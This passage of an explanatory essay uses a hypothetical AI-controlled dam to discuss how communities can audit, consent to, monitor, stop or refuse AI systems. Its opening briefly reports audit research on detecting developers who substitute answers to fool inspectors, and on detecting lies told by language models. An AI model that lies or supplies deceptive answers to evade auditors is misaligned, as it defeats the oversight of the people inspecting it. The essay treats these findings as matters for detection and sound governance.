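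Another task was to detect whether a developer was cheating by answering a query with the model's response to a different input. Access to the model's internals was decisive for this task. For instance, a vendor could make its housing software look fair by answering an application from one district with the result for a similar applicant from another, and an inspector who saw only the answers might never notice.

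The third task was to detect lies by four large language models. Some access to their internal layers was crucial, while more queries and computing power helped modestly. More access didn't always help with kinds of lies the auditing network hadn't encountered.

Goyal and colleagues conclude that auditors can sometimes substitute one resource for another. A company that refuses to open its model could offer more queries instead, and the community could accept if its question is about average differences. But estimates of how much of one resource replaces another are rough. The models in the first two tasks were small, and the auditing networks learned from examples with known answers, which a real inspector often lacks. Better methods might also achieve more with the same resources.

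### Terms for effects nobody can predict

Even a perfect inspection would leave the villagers' last two questions unanswered. They can still negotiate over what happens after the vote. The Expert Mechanism's 2018 guidance on free, prior and informed consent already asks for a stated duration, with review and renewal during the project. For the dam, the terms might look like this (the numbers are invented):

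| Term | What the dam agreement could say |
| --- | --- |
| Statement of unknowns | The company signs a list of effects nobody can predict and a separate list of conditions nobody has tried. |
| Staged trial | The system controls one gate for a year, with an operator on duty. It gets the other gates only after another vote. |
| Monitoring | Fishers record catches and near misses, and their hydrologist receives the raw release logs. |
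| Stopping rule | Operators take over if a gate opens more than ten minutes late, or if any of three named fishers asks them to. |
| Notice | The company reports any danger immediately and other new findings within a week, including findings from other rivers. |
| Renewal | Consent lapses after two years, or after a material change, unless the village votes to renew it. |
| Withdrawal | The company keeps the manual controls working and trained operators available. |
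| Compensation | A fund pays the fishers if catches fall below an agreed level. |

The statement needs two lists because the villagers can act on the second before they vote. If that list includes an untested condition, such as an iced-over gauge, they can ask someone to test the system under it.

Monitoring should begin before the system is in use, since nobody can tell whether catches have fallen without a record of earlier ones. The UN Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples describes a monitoring system led by Indigenous communities that began in the Philippines in 1994 and now operates in 13 countries. It covers subjects including land and resources, traditional knowledge and governance. Another set of tools, the Indigenous Navigator, lets communities decide whether to publish their data. The fishers could likewise record their catches without telling the company where their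 best pools are.

The two sides should settle the stopping rule before either knows whom it will favour. The rule should cover near misses, because they are usually more frequent than disasters and give an earlier warning. It also has to specify how to stop the system, because switching it off in the middle of a flood could be worse than leaving it on, unless an operator is ready to take over.

The villagers shouldn't rely on the law to define which incidents the company must report. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face attack didn't trigger mandatory reporting under California's SB 53, because the law limits "critical safety incidents" mainly to death, injury and catastrophic risk. A gate that opens late while nobody is in the river might not count under a similar definition, but the fishers would want to know. A reporting deadline matters too. OpenAI, for example, waited 29 days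 to tell Australia about the Medicare portal.

Material changes would include control of another gate, a new owner or a serious failure on another river. The company shouldn't be the only one to decide which changes are material, so the hydrologist needs to see a log of every change.

A renewal vote should also allow the village to change the terms. *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor, 2025) draws on interviews with 12 people who contribute to AI, study it, build it or campaign about it. It describes participation as a ladder, on which people first need information, then the chance to agree or refuse, and finally the power to shape the outcome. People can agree to take part in a project that ignores what they think. A village that may only accept or reject the company's new contract every two years still lacks the power to shape it.

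Compensation for unpredictable effects can't depend on proving fault. If catches halve in the sixth year, the cause could be the gates, a warm summer or a disease, and the fishery might fail before a lawsuit is settled. A fund that pays whenever catches fall below a set level avoids that dispute, although it will sometimes pay for losses the system didn't cause. The company should put the money in before the trial starts. The payments also mustn't depend on the village renewing its consent, or people who have lost their living will feel pressure to vote yes. The fund can't replace the sirens, because it can't compensate someone who has drowned.

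### What a trial can prove

Suppose the system runs for 300 days without a failure, and the company says this proves it is safe. Let p be the chance of a failure on any one day. If the days are independent, the chance of 300 days without a failure is

(1 − p)³⁰⁰

If a system has a probability p of failing on any day, independent of other days, its chance of getting through n days without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 300-day trial and a p of 1%, that chance is about 5%. A system that failed more often would have less than a 5% chance of getting through the trial, so statisticians call 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate. For n days without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n, because solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n, and −ln(0.05) is about 3.

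A failure rate of 1% a day is 3.65 failures a year. The system may fail much less often, or never, but the trial hasn't ruled out a rate that high.

| Days without a failure | 95% upper bound on the daily failure rate | Failures a year at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 | 9.5% | 35 |
| 100 | 3% | 11 |
| 300 | 1% | 3.6 |
| 1,095 (three years) | 0.27% | 1 |
| 10,950 (thirty years) | 0.027% | 0.1 |

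To rule out a failure rate above one in ten years at this level of confidence, the village would need thirty years without a failure, which is longer than the system's planned life. If the system failed once during the 300 days, the bound would rise only to about 1.6%. The villagers should therefore base any decision to stop after a first failure mainly on what happened and how bad it could have been.

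The calculation is too optimistic if the days aren't independent. The system may do well on ordinary days and do poorly only in floods. Suppose the 300 days included four floods and it handled all of them. Even if it misjudged half of all floods, it would have about a 6% chance of handling all four, so the trial is weak evidence of how it performs in floods. A trial that ran from June to March would also miss the spring snowmelt.

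The bound also assumes that the system doesn't change. If the company updates the model every month, no version runs for more than about 30 days, and a strict reader would use the first row of the table. Earlier versions still provide some evidence if someone can show that the changes were small.

The villagers can learn more from a trial by combining it with other evidence. If the simulator is realistic, 300 simulated floods without a mistake would put an upper bound of 1% on the chance of a mistake per flood. The system could also run alongside the human operators for several winters, recommending releases without controlling the gates. The fishers could then compare its recommendations with what the operators did, without the trial putting anyone in the water at risk.

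They would learn little from any of this about fishing customs in twenty years. For that question, the trial is meant to ensure the village can still stop while it learns.

### Systems nobody can withdraw

Stopping rules are useless if nobody can stop the system. A community that ends its agreement can't recall a speech model whose weights are public, because anyone can keep a copy. The community needs to identify the steps that can't be undone and decide before each one whether to allow it.

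Speakers of a small language may be under pressure to decide quickly. If only six elderly people still speak it fluently, waiting ten years to record them could be as irreversible as releasing the model. But the community can record them now and decide about AI later. If it then wants a speech model, it could keep the recordings and the model on its own computers and let the company use them through a connection the community can close. Someone could still copy the model's output, but the community would keep more options open than if it published the recordings and the model.

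The dam system has a less obvious point of no return, which comes when the company removes the manual controls or dismisses the operators. The agreement should require a separate vote before either step.

If the only version on offer is irreversible, the villagers need better evidence before they agree, and the people who could lose most should have a separate say. The extra safeguards may make the project unprofitable, as the company may argue, but the villagers have good reason to turn down a project that is profitable only when the village bears an unlimited and permanent risk.

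### The burden of being asked again

Renewable consent takes time from the people it is supposed to protect. The Expert Mechanism reports "research fatigue" in Greenland, where many Inuit are tired of constant research that brings no noticeable improvement to their communities. A village that had to meet about every software update might soon leave the decision to the few people with time to attend.

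The village can reduce the work of overseeing the system by letting a small committee pause it or reject an update without calling a meeting. Only the whole village could extend the system's powers, because a mistaken extension could kill people, while a mistaken pause would lose only some electricity. Minor changes could wait for one annual meeting. The company should pay for the committee's time, translation and the hydrologist.

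A company could also get permission without anyone changing their mind if the village votes again after each refusal. If each vote has a 30% chance of producing a yes, perhaps because different people turn up each time, five votes have an 83% chance of producing at least one yes (1 − 0.7⁵). The village should therefore require a substantially different proposal, or a reasonable interval, before it votes again.

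The company can fairly object that repeated renewals may prevent it from borrowing money for the dam. If each renewal has a 90% chance of success, the chance of getting through ten is only about 35%. The village could offer longer intervals between renewals once the trial has gone well, or agree in advance how to share the costs if it withdraws for reasons unrelated to safety. It shouldn't agree to a penalty so large that it can't withdraw.

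### When refusal is the reasonable answer

The villagers can refuse the system without proving that it is dangerous. If the company won't show the flood tests to them or their expert, it has denied them facts they need, and offers of sirens and compensation don't make up for that. They can refuse on similar grounds if the company won't run a cheap drought simulation or put its promises about updates in writing.

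Refusal is harder to judge when the company has been entirely open, because some unpredictability comes with almost anything new. The case for refusing is strongest when a failure could be severe and permanent, nobody can limit it, and the village can manage with its present arrangements. If the old operators miss dangerous floods every few years, refusing also puts people at risk, and a limited trial may be the more cautious choice.

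A refusal is more useful if the villagers say what would change their minds. If they refuse because the company hasn't simulated the three driest summers they remember, it knows what to do next. But they may refuse because they don't want a machine to control the river their families fish, however well it performs. More information won't remove that objection, and the company shouldn't treat it as a misunderstanding.
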